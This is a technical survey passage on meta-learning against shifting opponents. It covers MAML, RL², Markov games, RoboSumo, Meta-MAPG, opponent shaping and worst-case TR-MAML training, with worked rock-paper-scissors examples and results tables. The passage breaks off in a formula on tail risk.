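# Robust meta-learning when opponents change: few-shot, Bayesian and multi-agent methods

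## What does it mean for a learner's opponents to shift?

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. For example, a system that has practised on hundreds of pairs of animals can learn to tell a new pair apart from a handful of photographs, whereas ordinary training teaches a system to solve one problem, such as telling cats from dogs. The training tasks are drawn from a probability distribution, and the standard setting assumes that the tasks met after training come from the same distribution.

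In a competitive game, the best way to play depends largely on the other player. A program that plays poker or simulated sumo can practise against many opponents and learn to adjust to a new one within a few rounds, but the opponents it meets in use may differ from those it met in training. Any such difference is called opponent shift. It differs from a change of lighting in a photograph because the opponent gains when the learner loses, and so has a reason to change in whatever way hurts the learner most.

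### Two ways of learning to adapt

Meta-learning runs two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to one task, and the outer loop trains the starting point or memory that the inner loop uses, across many tasks. In supervised learning, each task has a small support set, which the learner uses to adapt, and a separate query set, which the outer loop uses to measure the result.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, put everything the outer loop learns into a set of initial weights. Their method goes by the name MAML. Write θ for the initial weights and Lᵢ(θ) for the loss of the model on task i. The inner loop takes a gradient step of size α on the support set:

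θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then looks for the θ that gives the lowest total loss after that step, measured on fresh data from the same tasks:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ))

A good θ in this sense can be mediocre on every task before it adapts, as long as one small gradient step on a given task brings a large improvement on that task. Finding such a θ requires taking a gradient through another gradient, which adds computation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the support set becomes a few episodes played with θ, the loss becomes the negative of the total reward, and the query set becomes a new batch of episodes played with θ′ᵢ.

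*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) keeps the weights fixed during adaptation. The method trains a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each time step to the next. At every step the network receives the current situation, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. Its internal state persists through all the episodes spent on one task and resets only when a new task begins. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward over the whole series of episodes, so it favours networks that identify the task early. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the activations. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out that the policy need not be recurrent, as long as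 it takes its history as input, and that adaptation through the input alone is also called in-context adaptation.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with unknown winning chances. With five machines and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 78.7 wins, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a rule theorists designed for this problem, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins index 463.7. The test machines came from the same distribution as the training machines, which Duan and colleagues describe as the prior knowledge that the agent gains from training.

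RL² and MAML both produce a meta-policy, which is a policy whose actions depend on its whole history with the current task. Beck and colleagues note that RL² directly optimizes for the best possible policy on the training distribution and can adapt after every step, while MAML must wait for complete episodes. On a task outside that distribution, MAML can still use gradient descent, which under the right conditions can keep improving the policy with more data, whereas RL²'s recurrent network has only the routine it learned in training.

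### Opponents as tasks

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that other agents can appear in this model only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the opponent also chooses actions. In state s, the learner picks action a while the opponent picks action o. The learner receives reward R(s, a, o), the opponent receives −R(s, a, o), and the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, o).

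Now suppose that the opponent follows a fixed policy π′, which plays o in state s with probability π′(o | s). Averaging over its moves removes the opponent from the equations:

R′(s, a) = Σₒ π′(o | s) R(s, a, o)

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ π′(o | s) T(s′ | s, a, o)

When an opponent's policy is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent algorithms suffice against an opponent who does not learn. If the opponent reacts to past moves by a fixed rule, adding those moves to the state makes the problem a Markov decision process again.

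Each opponent policy therefore defines a task, and an opponent pool, a set of policies with a frequency for each, defines a task distribution. Beck and colleagues write the training objective as the learner's expected return against an opponent drawn from a distribution p(π′). MAML and RL² then apply without modification. MAML adapts on a few games against one opponent, and the series of episodes in RL² is a match. The learner is not told which opponent it faces and must infer this from play. A Bayesian learner does so explicitly by updating a probability for each possible opponent.

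### Rock-paper-scissors with a lopsided pool

Repeated rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game in which a shift in opponents matters. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In this example, the pool of opponents is 90% rock-lovers, 5% paper-lovers and 5% scissors-lovers, and each opponent plays its favourite move 60% of the time and each other move 20% of the time. Such opponents are plausible, since *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s, and one of those programs plays exactly like the scissors-lover.

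Average earnings per round are as follows.

| Learner's policy | Against rock-lovers | Against paper-lovers | Against scissors-lovers | Over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.34 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Uniform (each move a third of the time) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right counter to each type | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

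A best response is a policy that has the highest average return against a given opponent, so always playing paper is the best response to a rock-lover. Regret measures how far a learner's return falls short of the best response's. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) define a meta-policy's regret on a task as the return of the best policy for that task minus the meta-policy's average return over its episodes on it. Always playing paper has a regret of 0 against rock-lovers, 0.4 against paper-lovers and 0.8 against scissors-lovers.

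Averaged over the pool, that comes to only 0.06 a round. A learner that recognised every opponent immediately would gain no more than this over one that never adapts, so training on this pool gives little reward for learning to recognise the rare types. If all the opponents became scissors-lovers, always playing paper would earn −0.4 a round, and a learner that recognised them immediately would earn 0.8 more.

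Uniform play earns 0 before and after such a change. It is the equilibrium policy of the game. In a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a fixed amount, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. For rock-paper-scissors Littman obtains a value of 0 and the uniform policy by linear programming. Exploitability measures how far a policy π falls short of that guarantee. With v for the value of the game and J(π, π′) for the learner's expected return against π′,

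exploitability(π) = v − (minimum over π′ of J(π, π′))

Uniform play has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who plays only scissors wins every round. But uniform play has a regret of 0.4 against every type in the pool, because its average payoff is 0 and the best response would average 0.4.

Predictable play can lose almost as many points to real competition programs as the formula allows. In 1,000-round matches against the pool of Lanctot and colleagues, always playing paper lost 613.5 points on average and 999.2 against the worst opponent, while choosing moves uniformly at random averaged 0.

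A policy that beats familiar opponents may still be easy to exploit. Littman used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, to train two policies for a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One trained against a random player and the other against a second learner, and both won more than 99% of their games against the random player. He then froze each policy, which reduced the game to a single-agent task, and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither policy won any games against its challenger. He also trained two policies with a variant of Q-learning that assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and these won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers. A fully trained policy of this kind should break even, so Littman concluded that his had not yet converged.

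### Four kinds of opponent shift

In the mildest shift, only the proportions of opponents change. The learner still meets the same three types, but most or all of its opponents are now scissors-lovers. This is an in-support shift, because every opponent met in use also occurred in training. A fixed distribution over tasks still describes the situation, but it differs from the training distribution. An adversary could cause such a shift deliberately. If it could only choose which of these opponents the learner faces, it would send scissors-lovers to a learner that always plays paper. Worst-case training addresses this case most directly, because it minimises the loss on the hardest tasks or mixtures of tasks instead of the average loss.

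New fixed opponents are an out-of-support shift because training gave them no weight. One program in the competition pool plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. It plays each move equally often, so a learner that has only practised finding an opponent's favourite move will find no favourite and earn about 0. A player who noticed the order would win every round. The new opponents may well have a stable distribution of their own, and a designer with access to it could train the learner again. Without that access, the learner relies on whatever carries over from the old tasks, which can leave it worse off than if nothing had carried over. Ajay and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated robot that searches efficiently for goals inside its training region but fails when the region grows slightly. Beck and colleagues consider an agent that has learned to search along a semicircle.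 If the goals move to the opposite side, this habit slows its learning.

Opponents that learn between rounds change during a match. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, built a test in which two simulated robots wrestle for many rounds and either may update its policy after each one. They treat the changing opponent as a sequence of stationary tasks, each dependent on the one before. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock, keeps losing to paper and drifts towards scissors would produce such a sequence, and the learner's own success would cause the drift. Meta-learning usually assumes a stationary task distribution that the agent cannot influence, according to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and this drift violates that assumption. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning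 to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models the process as a Markov chain of joint policies, in which the learner can influence how the other agents' policies change.

A fixed distribution of tasks can still cover opponents that learn, if each task includes the opponent's learning process. Beck and colleagues define the task as the opponent's learning algorithm together with what it has learned so far. Training repeatedly resets the opponent to its starting point, so the learner practises against every stage of the opponent's development. The rock-lover's drift from its first round to its last then becomes one long task. This works to the extent that the opponents met in use start from similar points and learn by similar rules. The speed of change probably matters too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate opponents whose policy changes by at most a small amount per round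 from those that may switch abruptly, which can make recent experience useless at once.

An adaptive adversary chooses its behaviour in response to the learner, including the way the learner adapts. Suppose the learner always counters the opponent's most frequent move so far, breaking ties in favour of the latest move. Against each of the three types in the pool, it soon settles on the best response and earns about 0.4 a round. But an adversary who knows this rule can keep the same tally, predict the learner's next move and beat it, so the learner earns −1 a round from the second round on.

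No distribution fixed before training can describe this opponent, because the opponent depends on the meta-policy that training produces. Any such adversary, written as a program, is a fixed policy and could be added to the pool. But the best response to the retrained learner would then be different, and the adversary would switch to it.

Regret also becomes harder to interpret. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that its standard definition is no longer adequate, since the best action can change from step to step as the adversary reacts. Calculating what constant rock would have earned against the recorded moves means little if the adversary would have responded to constant rock with paper. Exploitability avoids this problem because it is measured against the opponent's best reply to the whole meta-policy.

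## How well do meta-learned policies keep up with an opponent that is learning?

An opponent that learns between rounds may update its policy after only a few games, leaving what the learner has worked out about it out of date. Al-Shedivat and colleagues described their 2017 method as the first attempt to use meta-learning in this setting. It trains the learner to anticipate how the opponent will change, but assumes the learner cannot affect that change. Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method, drops this assumption. Later work supports Meta-MAPG's main idea, mostly in small games. One group tried to repeat the 2017 robot experiments and could not.

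### Adapting to one opponent in order to beat the next

The 2017 method is a variant of MAML, which scores the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on fresh games against the same opponent i. Al-Shedivat and colleagues score them against the opponent's next version instead. They model the successive versions as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each version depends only on the one before it. The outer loop then solves

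minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ₊₁(θ′ᵢ)

averaged over many such chains. The main assumption is that games against one version contain some information about the next.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent favours rock in one round, scissors in the next, then paper, then rock again. A learner trained with MAML's loss would play paper after the rock round and lose 0.4 points a game when the opponent switched to scissors. A learner trained with the loss on consecutive pairs would play rock instead and earn 0.4 points a game.

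Each training iteration draws a batch of pairs of consecutive opponent versions. For each pair, the learner plays several episodes against the earlier version with the starting weights θ, takes a few gradient steps (three in the experiments), and plays the later version with the updated weights. The outer loop improves both θ and the sizes of the gradient steps. Every adaptation starts again from θ. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried carrying the weights over from round to round, but training became unstable and often diverged.

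This recipe requires games played with θ against every version. A simulator can supply them in training, but in a real match the learner meets each version only once and would rather play it with its latest adapted weights. The update therefore has to use games that the "wrong" policy produced. Importance weights correct for this:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α · (1/K) Σₖ [π_θ(τₖ) / π_θ′ᵢ₋₁(τₖ)] ∇Lᵢ(τₖ)

Here τₖ is one of K recorded episodes, and the fraction is the probability of that episode under θ divided by its probability under the weights in use when it was recorded. An episode that is twice as likely under θ counts double. The learner also stores and reuses its last 75 episodes, which makes the updates less noisy.

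### RoboSumo

To test the method, Al-Shedivat and colleagues built RoboSumo, a physics simulation in which two robots try to push each other out of a ring or make the other's body touch the ground. Each robot is a four-legged Ant, a six-legged Bug or an eight-legged Spider. At equal masses the Bug beat the Spider in 90% of games, so the designers made the Ant and the Spider heavier until each pairing was close to even.

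Al-Shedivat and colleagues call their many-round matches iterated adaptation games. Their main experiment used 100 rounds of three episodes each. The learner faced unfamiliar opponents whose policies had been saved beforehand, so the opponents did not learn during the match. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had trained one opponent of each type by self-play and saved its policy after every training iteration. Each round used the next saved version, starting from version 700. Each new version had 90 more episodes of self-play training than the last, whereas the learner had three episodes to adapt to it.

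They compared the meta-learner with RL² and with "tracking", their name for a policy that continued ordinary training during the match. All three used recurrent networks. The table gives the percentage of wins over the last 25 rounds.

| Learner and opponent | RL² | Continued training | Meta-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant against Ant | 24.9 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Ant against Bug | 21.0 | 15.6 | 34.6 |
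| Ant against Spider | 24.8 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| Bug against Ant | 33.5 | 26.6 | 39.5 |
| Bug against Bug | 28.6 | 21.2 | 43.7 |
| Bug against Spider | 45.8 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Spider against Ant | 40.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| Spider against Bug | 38.4 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Spider against Spider | 33.9 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

The meta-learner has the highest win rate in eight of the nine pairings, although the margins of error are about 4 to 14 points and several of the gaps fall within them. In most pairings its win rate rose within about 100 episodes, while the other methods often got worse during the match. It won more than half its games in only one pairing. Draws are possible, so it did not necessarily lose most games in the others, but it is better described as keeping up with its opponents than as beating them.

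An experiment without opponents showed a similar pattern. A six-legged robot had to keep walking while two of its legs gradually lost power over seven episodes. On pairs of legs held out from training, the meta-learner did worse than the other methods in the first episode, matched them after one or two more, and did much better by the sixth and seventh.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran a tournament among 105 agents, which combined the three bodies with seven kinds of policy and adaptation and five stages of training. They paired agents at random for 1,000 matches of 100 rounds and rated them with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings. The two highest-rated agents were meta-learners, and based on the ratings, the best of them would be expected to beat the best agent of any other kind 69% of the time. When the researchers made ten copies of each agent and then repeatedly removed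 losers and duplicated winners, meta-learners dominated within ten generations. The tournament is in one respect a better test than playing against recorded opponents, because both players could adapt to each other during the match. But the agents came from the same training curriculum, and none had trained to find weaknesses in how a meta-learner adapts.

### Too much data and too much change

The meta-learner's advantage depended on having very little data. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues raised the number of episodes per round from 3 towards 90, its win rate hardly changed, while continued training improved and overtook it above about 50 episodes per round. The meta-learner gained little from the extra data because it always takes three steps from θ, with step sizes fixed in training, however many games it has seen. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggested more flexible updates as future work.

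The second limit is how fast the opponent changes. In a separate experiment, one Ant tried to learn to adapt while its opponent, another Ant, took between 1 and 10 update steps per training iteration. The learner reached non-negative reward by the end of training only when the opponent took at most 4 steps. With faster opponents, the outer loop never found a useful way to adapt during training. The limit of 4 is specific to this pair of robots and this learning rate, but the experiment shows that the method can fail even when the opponent is simply learning and not trying to confuse the learner.

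### Counting the learner's influence

When opponents are recorded, the learner's play in one round cannot affect the opponent it faces in the next. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper that introduced Meta-MAPG, calls this setup contrived. A real opponent learns from its games against the learner, so the learner's play in round one partly determines how the opponent plays in round two.

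Meta-MAPG puts this influence into the gradient. Let θ₀ be the learner's starting weights, θₗ its weights in round l, ωₗ the opponent's weights in that round, τₗ the games they play, and G the learner's return in the final round. The gradient with respect to θ₀ is the average of

G · [ ∇log π(τ₀ | θ₀) + Σₗ ∇log π(τₗ | θₗ) + Σₗ ∇log π(τₗ | ωₗ) ]

with both sums running over the later rounds. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the own-learning term, follows the effect of θ₀ on the learner's later weights, and the 2017 method already had it. The third is the peer-learning term. It follows the effect of θ₀ on the opponent's later weights, and is zero if the opponent learns independently of the learner.

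A game from the paper shows what goes wrong without the third term. The learner picks a number x and the opponent picks y. The learner receives xy and the opponent −xy. Before the round that counts, each takes one gradient step of size α:

x₁ = x + αy

y₁ = y − αx

The learner chooses x to maximize x₁y₁. The correct gradient with respect to x is y₁ − αx₁, where the second term comes from the opponent's update. The 2017 method uses only y₁. For a given y, it therefore stops at x = y/α, where the opponent's update has moved it to y₁ = 0 and the learner earns nothing. Starting from x = 0 and not training would have earned αy². The full gradient stops at x = (1 − α²)y/(2α), which maximizes x₁y₁. At α = 0.75, the value in the paper, this earns about 0.81y², compared with 0.75y² for x = 0. Training with the 2017 gradient also made the learner worse in the paper's simulations.

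The larger tests used opponents that updated by policy gradient seven times, once after each batch of games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Meta-MAPG learned to cooperate at first, which moved the opponent towards cooperation. It then defected. In rock-paper-scissors, it accepted small losses in the first two rounds and earned more in the later ones. The other methods won early, but their opponents soon moved towards choosing each move equally often. Influencing the opponent was harder in rock-paper-scissors than in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because a zero-sum game gives the opponent no reason to cooperate.

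One test in the prisoner's dilemma used opponents whose starting policies overlapped less with those in training. Meta-MAPG's total reward over the match fell from 13.77 to 11.12, while the 2017 method's rose from 6.13 to 7.60, so the new opponents cannot simply have been harder. Meta-MAPG kept a clear lead, but the shift was mild because the starting policies still overlapped with those in training and the opponents kept learning by the same rule.

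Two further results show how much Meta-MAPG relies on predicting that rule. It needs the opponent's weights during training, and a version that estimated them from the opponent's moves scored lower, though still above the 2017 method. Performance also generally fell as the batches of games between updates shrank from 64 to 4, because small batches make the opponent's updates noisier and harder to predict.

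### What later work has confirmed and changed

The peer-learning term resembles one in LOLA, a 2018 method that adjusts a player's policy by looking ahead to the opponent's next update. LOLA belongs to a family of methods now called opponent shaping. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a general form, in which the gradient has a direct part and a part that passes through some internal state of the opponent. In LOLA that state is the opponent's weights, but it can also be the opponent's beliefs. Other methods, such as M-FOS, avoid differentiating through the opponent's internal state. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends opponent shaping to language models, describes how M-FOS treats a series of updates as a game of its own and uses reinforcement learning to find policies that steer the opponent well.

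There is now stronger evidence that a learner can steer a gradient-following opponent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an update rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in its own games. By the end of a series of prisoner's dilemma matches, a simple gradient learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent using the rule cooperated in 16.4%. When the agent instead played its final policy unchanged from the first match, the opponent cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the steering came from the way the policy changed over time.

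In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-MAPG's terms separately and together, measuring how often two learners reached the cooperative outcome of a game. In Stag Hunt, where two players gain most by coordinating on a risky choice, ordinary policy gradient reached it in 27% of runs and full Meta-MAPG in 42%. In the prisoner's dilemma the figures were 8% and 37%. The own-learning term alone gave the same results as ordinary policy gradient, while the peer-learning term alone reached cooperation in 42% of Stag Hunt runs and 32% of prisoner's dilemma runs. The 2021 paper had found that removing either term hurt performance. Both findings can be right, because the earlier experiment measured reward during adaptation and the later one measured which outcome the players reached. The benefit was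 fragile with neural networks. Only one environment, a cooking game, showed a difference between the methods, and even there the median result was zero for all of them and a single run produced most of the apparent gain.

In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier methods, including Meta-MAPG, which most of them had worked on, for accounting for only a limited number of future updates. A learner with a short horizon may sacrifice reward to influence its opponent, then give up just before its reward improves. Their new method, FURTHER, maximises average reward over the indefinite future and infers the opponent's policy from its behaviour. They tested it in RoboSumo again, this time with both robots learning from their games against each other. FURTHER won 60.6% of games against one other learning method and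 63.9% against another.

That result does not confirm the 2017 figures, because the reward function and the competitors were different. The Meta-MAPG team had tried RoboSumo earlier and could not reproduce the original results with the default reward weights. They found training very sensitive to the relative weights of the shaped rewards, the extra rewards that guide early learning. Outside robotics, Lee and colleagues left two published opponent-shaping methods out of their comparison because the methods failed reproduction checks.

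### Gradual change and hostile change

In all these successes, the opponent's policy changes by a rule that the learner has practised against. In RoboSumo, successive versions of the opponent were one training iteration apart. Meta-MAPG's opponents followed a gradient in both training and testing. FURTHER's model of the opponent assumes gradual change and penalises estimates that jump from one moment to the next. For opponents like these, a few games help predict the near future, and meta-learning can teach a policy to use them. After an abrupt switch, the same games provide little information about the new policy, so extrapolating from them doesn't help much. The learner has to recognise that its recent experience is obsolete.

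A hostile opponent can do more damage than a random switch would. The learner trained on the cycle rock, scissors, paper plays rock after meeting a rock-lover, because it expects a scissors-lover next. An opponent who notices this can reverse the cycle, so that the learner plays rock against a paper-lover and loses 0.4 points a game in every round. Training on both directions would teach the learner to play scissors after meeting a rock-lover, which earns 0.2 on average. But the opponent can then stay with rock, and the learner loses 0.4 again.

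The games a learner adapts on are also less reliable evidence when the opponent is learning from them too. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that computed new responses between sessions to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. A player can test a strategy against such a program only by using it, which also reveals it to the program. The strategy's past wins can therefore overstate its chance of winning the next game.

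Modelling the opponent's learning does not remove this weakness, since the model can be wrong. Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and a related method learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against simple gradient learners. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and both do badly if neither swerves, these methods and the agent using the new rule did not swerve, so they mostly crashed. They did better in other games, and training against purpose-built exploiters made the new rule harder to exploit. Meta-MAPG takes a similar risk in rock-paper-scissors by giving up points in the first two rounds because a gradient learner will return them later. An opponent who takes those points and then plays uniformly at random keeps them, on average, for the rest of the match.

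## What does training for the hardest tasks achieve in few-shot learning?

Worst-case training is the most direct defence against an adversary who can only choose which familiar tasks a learner faces. Researchers have mostly developed it for supervised few-shot learning, where a model has no opponent and adapts to a new prediction problem from a few labelled examples. Task-Robust MAML (2020), the first such method, has a guarantee for any mixture of its training tasks. In its tests, it greatly improved the worst results but usually did somewhat worse on common tasks. Later methods relax the worst-case objective or reduce the computation it needs, and often improve average results too. A 2025 test suggests that much of this advantage disappears when ordinary training gets the same amount of data.

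### From the average to the maximum

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, kept MAML's inner loop and changed what the outer loop minimises. They use "task" for a whole family of few-shot problems, such as all problems with characters from one alphabet. Write Fᵢ(θ) for the average loss on task i after adaptation:

Fᵢ(θ) = average over problems j in task i of Lᵢⱼ(θ − α ∇Lᵢⱼ(θ))

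If task i supplies mᵢ of the m training problems, MAML solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) Fᵢ(θ)

A task that supplies 1% of the problems gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it. Task-Robust MAML, or TR-MAML, looks only at the task with the highest loss:

minimise over θ: maxᵢ Fᵢ(θ)

The hardest task can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to optimise directly. Collins and colleagues therefore introduce a weight pᵢ for each of the n tasks:

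minimise over θ: max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ Fᵢ(θ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

The set of all such weights is the probability simplex. Both problems have the same solution because a weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and putting all the weight on the hardest task gives exactly that loss. The second version also shows that the method protects against in-support shifts, which change only how often the known tasks occur. Whatever the frequencies, the average loss of θ is no higher than its loss on the hardest task.

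In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors pool, training on the average gives a learner little reward for learning to recognise the rare types, while training on the maximum gives much more. A learner that doesn't adapt can guarantee itself at most 0 a round, which it gets by playing uniformly. If it recognised each type immediately, its worst result would rise to 0.4 a round.

### Training the model and the weights together

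TR-MAML starts with equal weights and repeats two updates. The first is a descent step on the model, and the second an ascent step on the weights:

θ ← θ − η₁ Σᵢ pᵢ ∇Fᵢ(θ)

p ← Π[p + η₂ (F₁(θ), …, Fₙ(θ))]

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and both updates use the values of θ and p from the start of the iteration. The gradient of the objective with respect to pᵢ is Fᵢ(θ), so harder tasks gain weight. The projection Π then finds the closest point on the simplex by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative results to zero.

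Suppose three tasks have equal weights and losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. With η₂ = 0.5, the ascent step gives 0.43, 0.53 and 0.78. These add up to 1.75, so the projection subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving about 0.18, 0.28 and 0.53. The next model update gives the third task more than half the weight. If its loss falls below the others, its weight falls again.

Computing every loss at every step would be slow, so TR-MAML samples C of the n tasks uniformly, takes one problem from each, and multiplies the results by n/C. The estimated gradients are then correct on average, but they can be noisy. The sinusoid experiment described below used 100 training tasks and batches of 25 problems. If all the weight were on one task, three batches in four would omit it and leave θ unchanged, and the fourth would multiply its gradient by four. Collins and colleagues bound the mean squared size of the estimated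 gradient for p by n(n + C − 1)B²/C, where B is the largest possible loss. For a fixed batch size, this bound grows roughly as n². They recommend grouping similar problems into a small number of tasks, which also keeps the projection fast. In their experiments, TR-MAML took about as long to run as MAML.

TR-MAML's convergence rate depends on whether the losses Fᵢ are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If they are, it reaches a duality gap of ε after on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, the best possible rate for this kind of problem. The duality gap is a measure of error that is zero only when changing θ alone can't lower the loss and changing p alone can't raise it. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. On the order of max(1/ε⁵, 1/δ⁵) evaluations are enough to find a θ where the size of the gradient is at most ε, together with weights p whose loss is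 within δ of the worst possible. Halving both tolerances then takes 32 times as many evaluations, compared with 4 times for halving ε in the convex case. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee that θ is a good initialisation.

### Which new tasks the guarantee covers

Collins and colleagues' Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to some new tasks. Let Dᵢ be the probability distribution of problems in training task i, and suppose that the new task has the distribution

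D_new = Σᵢ aᵢ Dᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ aᵢ = 1

Each problem in the new task then comes from training task i with probability aᵢ. Let θ* be the solution of the worst-case training problem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training problems,

F_new(θ*) ≤ maxᵢ F̂ᵢ(θ*) + Σᵢ aᵢ [2Rᵢ + B √(log(n/δ) / (2mᵢ))]

F̂ᵢ is the average loss on the training problems from task i. Rᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models could fit random noise. The square root shrinks as the number of training problems per task grows.

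The proof uses the fact that the loss on a mixture of tasks is the average of the individual task losses, weighted by each task's share of the mixture, and therefore cannot exceed the largest of them. The remaining terms account for the difference between the training problems and new problems from the same tasks.

The theorem covers mixtures of the training tasks, but not everything that lies between them. If the training tasks are sine waves with amplitudes of 1 and 5, a mixture contains waves of both amplitudes but none of amplitude 3. A new alphabet is not a mixture of old alphabets either, and an image that an attacker has altered may not belong to any training task. The theorem would cover an opponent who randomly picks one of the training types before each match, but not one who plays in a way that no training opponent did.

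Even for mixtures of tasks, the guarantee is only as good as the worst training result. If one task cannot be learned from a few examples, the bound is high for every mixture, including those that hardly contain that task.

### Sinusoids and alphabets

The theorem does not cover most of the test tasks in the experiments, because they were not mixtures of training tasks. In the first experiment, each problem was to reconstruct a sine wave a·sin(x − b) from 5 or 10 points. Collins and colleagues divided the amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 into 490 narrow intervals and treated each interval as a task. They trained on 95 easy tasks, with amplitudes up to 1.05, and 5 hard ones, with amplitudes above 4.95, then tested on all 490. Both methods used the same small network and adapted it with one gradient step.

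With 5 points, the mean squared error on the worst test task fell from 3.89 with MAML to 2.82 with TR-MAML, while the average over all tasks rose from 1.02 to 1.09. With 10 points, the worst error fell from 2.57 to 1.68 and the average rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the worst errors overlap slightly in both cases. Still, in both cases the worst error fell by much more than the average rose.

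The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In a 20-way 1-shot problem, the model sees one example of each of 20 characters and then classifies new examples. All the characters in a problem came from the same alphabet, which makes them harder to tell apart. The model trained on 25 alphabets and was tested on 20 new ones.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with MAML before the arrow and TR-MAML after it. The first column weights each training alphabet by how often it occurs in MAML's training.

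| Problem | Training, weighted by frequency | Worst training alphabet | Average test alphabet | Worst test alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 98.4 → 97.4 | 82.4 → 95.0 | 93.5 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 85.3 |
| 20-way 1-shot | 99.2 → 92.2 | 33.9 → 82.4 | 67.6 → 74.3 | 49.7 → 58.4 |
| 20-way 5-shot | 99.7 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 94.6 | 80.0 → 87.6 | 67.9 → 78.2 |

In the 20-way problems, TR-MAML did better on new alphabets even on average, partly because MAML sampled each training alphabet in proportion to the number of possible problems it contained. An alphabet of 40 characters contains about 138 billion sets of 20 characters, while one of 25 characters contains 53,130, so MAML would almost never train on the smaller one. MAML's 99.2% is therefore mostly its accuracy on a few large alphabets. For sets of five characters, the ratio between the two alphabets is only about 12 to 1.

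TR-MAML samples the alphabets uniformly before applying its weights, so the Omniglot comparison changes both the sampling and the weighting. MAML with uniform sampling might have achieved part of the gain, but Collins and colleagues did not report that comparison. The sinusoid experiment is cleaner because both methods sampled the training tasks equally often.

### The worst fraction instead of the worst task

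Minimising the maximum loss can make a model very conservative if the hardest task is extremely rare. Wang, Lv and colleagues proposed minimising tail risk instead in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023). Tail risk is the average loss over the worst fraction q of tasks. It equals the ordinary average when q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q approaches 0. If ten equally likely tasks have losses from 1 to 10, the tail risk for q = 0.3 is the average of 8, 9 and 10, which is 9.

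Tail risk has another form that is easier to optimise:

minimise over θ and ξ: ξ + (1/q) · average over tasks of max(loss − ξ, 0)

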